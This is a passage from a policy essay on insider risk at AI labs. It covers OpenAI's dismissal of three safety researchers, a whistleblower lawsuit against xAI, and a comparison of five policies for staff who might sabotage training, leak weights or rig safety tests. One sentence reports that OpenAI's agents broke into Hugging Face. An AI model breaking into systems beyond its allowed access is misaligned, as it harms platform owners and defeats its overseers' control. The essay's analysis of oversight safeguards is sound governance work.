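On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but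 gave no public details.

The three replied a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each gave a different account:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. He said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The letter says the company was still writing its policies for the investigation while he worked on it.
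- Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said that he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

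Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said they had broken clear policies, and it did not link its decision to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

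Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons that it cannot publish without revealing more confidential information or risking a lawsuit, and three people who have just lost their jobs are not neutral witnesses. But the dispute shows how much argument even a fairly concrete rule can cause. Investigators can establish whether somebody opened an email or sent a file. They would have far less evidence to judge whether Korbak cared enough about humanity. According to the letter, staff are now "left guessing where the line is", and a rule about attitudes would make them much less certain.

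Kim's lawsuit against xAI gives more detail, but only from his side. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) says he joined in April 2024, when the company had about 30 staff, after asking its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, and a co-founder how it handled risk. He came to believe that its chatbot, Grok, was biased against some racial groups and might help people make weapons. He told his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, and later presented his findings on bias to Elon Musk.

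The complaint alleges that on 15 September 2025 Ba took Kim to an interview room and told him the safety project was "not working out". Kim phoned Hendrycks, who said there was no basis for dismissing him. Ba had Kim end the call and fired him. Hendrycks argued with Ba again that night and, according to Kim, reported that Ba kept changing his reason for the firing. Kim is suing partly under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees who report, even to their own managers, conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately comment, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management.

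If Kim's account is true, a manager could remove a critic under at-will employment just by saying that the person was "not working out". That weakens the objection a little, since managers would not need a rule about beliefs to dismiss critics. But screening could help a manager defend the dismissal in court. Once a Californian employee has shown that whistleblowing contributed to their dismissal, the employer must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for a legitimate reason. An old message in which the employee wondered whether humans deserve to survive might look like such a reason.

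The complaint also alleges that Ba dismissed safety work as useless and told Kim in 2024 that "AI will kill us all anyway". This is one party's disputed account of a conversation, and even as alleged, the remark is a forecast, not a wish. A rule against anti-humanist views could cover it only if the rule were carelessly written. The example also shows a practical problem with any rule about beliefs, because supervisors would normally be responsible for enforcing it, even if they held the targeted views themselves.

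### Five policies compared

The table compares five things a company could do. They can be combined, and some are much easier to defend in court than others.

| Policy | What it would catch | What it would cost | Does it reach leaders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude everyone with the view | People who admit to it, nearly all of them harmless | Lost talent, lawsuits and guarded conversation | Only if the board applies it to them |
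| Ask only for the most sensitive posts | The few people in those posts who answer honestly | Some legal risk; one or two people moved to other jobs | Rarely, because the posts are technical |
| Act only on conduct or stated intent | People who prepare an act or tell someone about it | Investigations, mistaken reports and an appeals process | In principle, if staff dare to report a boss |
| Use safeguards that work whatever staff believe | Lone insiders with any motive | Slower work and more staff time | Partly, because leaders can grant exceptions |
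| Make leaders state their position | Leaders who answer candidly, or later contradict themselves | Little money; embarrassment if the answers leak | Yes |

Excluding everyone who holds such views is the least efficient policy. In the worked example, the company would have to replace 60 people to remove at most 38% of its risk of sabotage. The policy would also have stopped DeepMind from hiring Sutton in 2017, when he was already one of the most important researchers in the field. It would be the hardest to defend before a British tribunal, because the company could not claim any reason for acting except the belief.

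Screening only the staff in the most sensitive posts would be more reasonable. If 50 people could copy the weights or alter a training run unsupervised, and 3% of them held the view, the company would expect to find one or two, and could move them to other posts without ending their careers. This would still remove at most 38% of the risk in those posts, or at most 19% if half of those who held the view lied. The company would do better to ask whether the person would ever release a model, or weaken its safeguards, without permission. This question concerns the job, so it carries less legal risk than one about the fate of humanity, and honest answers would distinguish Dana from Owen. Dana could lie, but a written promise not to do these things would make it easier to dismiss her if she broke it.

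A policy based on conduct or stated intent best fits both American and British law. Its definition would need to be simple enough for staff with no training in philosophy to apply. It would cover "I'm going to get this model out before they retrain it" but not "I think this model deserves to be free." The company would still miss anyone who planned alone and kept quiet until the last moment. OpenAI's dispute shows that a conduct rule can also leave staff suspicious if the company does not explain how it applied the rule. An AI company could copy the nuclear plants' review process, preferably with a reviewer from outside the safety team's chain of command.

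Safeguards that work whatever staff believe would catch the widest range of people. If two engineers must approve every change to a training run, the company should choose the second at random, because two friends from the same movement might otherwise approve each other's changes. If a team makes 200 such changes a week and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews would take 50 hours a week, a little more than one full-time engineer's work.

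Two-person approval does little about a badly run safety test, but repeating some tests would help. If a separate team repeated a random one in ten tests, a tester who had rigged 20 tests would have about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of having none of them repeated.

Because a chief executive can often waive these safeguards, boards could ask leaders to put their position in writing, either for the board itself or for an outside auditor. A general question would be useless, since every chief executive now knows to say that humans must stay in charge. More specific questions would be harder to answer with a slogan:

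- Would you release a model if your head of safety objected in writing?
- Which decisions would you never give to an AI, even if it made them better than people?
- Who could stop you, and how quickly?

A leader could lie here too, but directors could compare the answers with later decisions. If a founder controls the votes and directors cannot act on what they learn, an auditor who can publish a warning would matter more. The companies that signed the White House Accord could include such a statement in the standards they are due to set by the end of January 2027.
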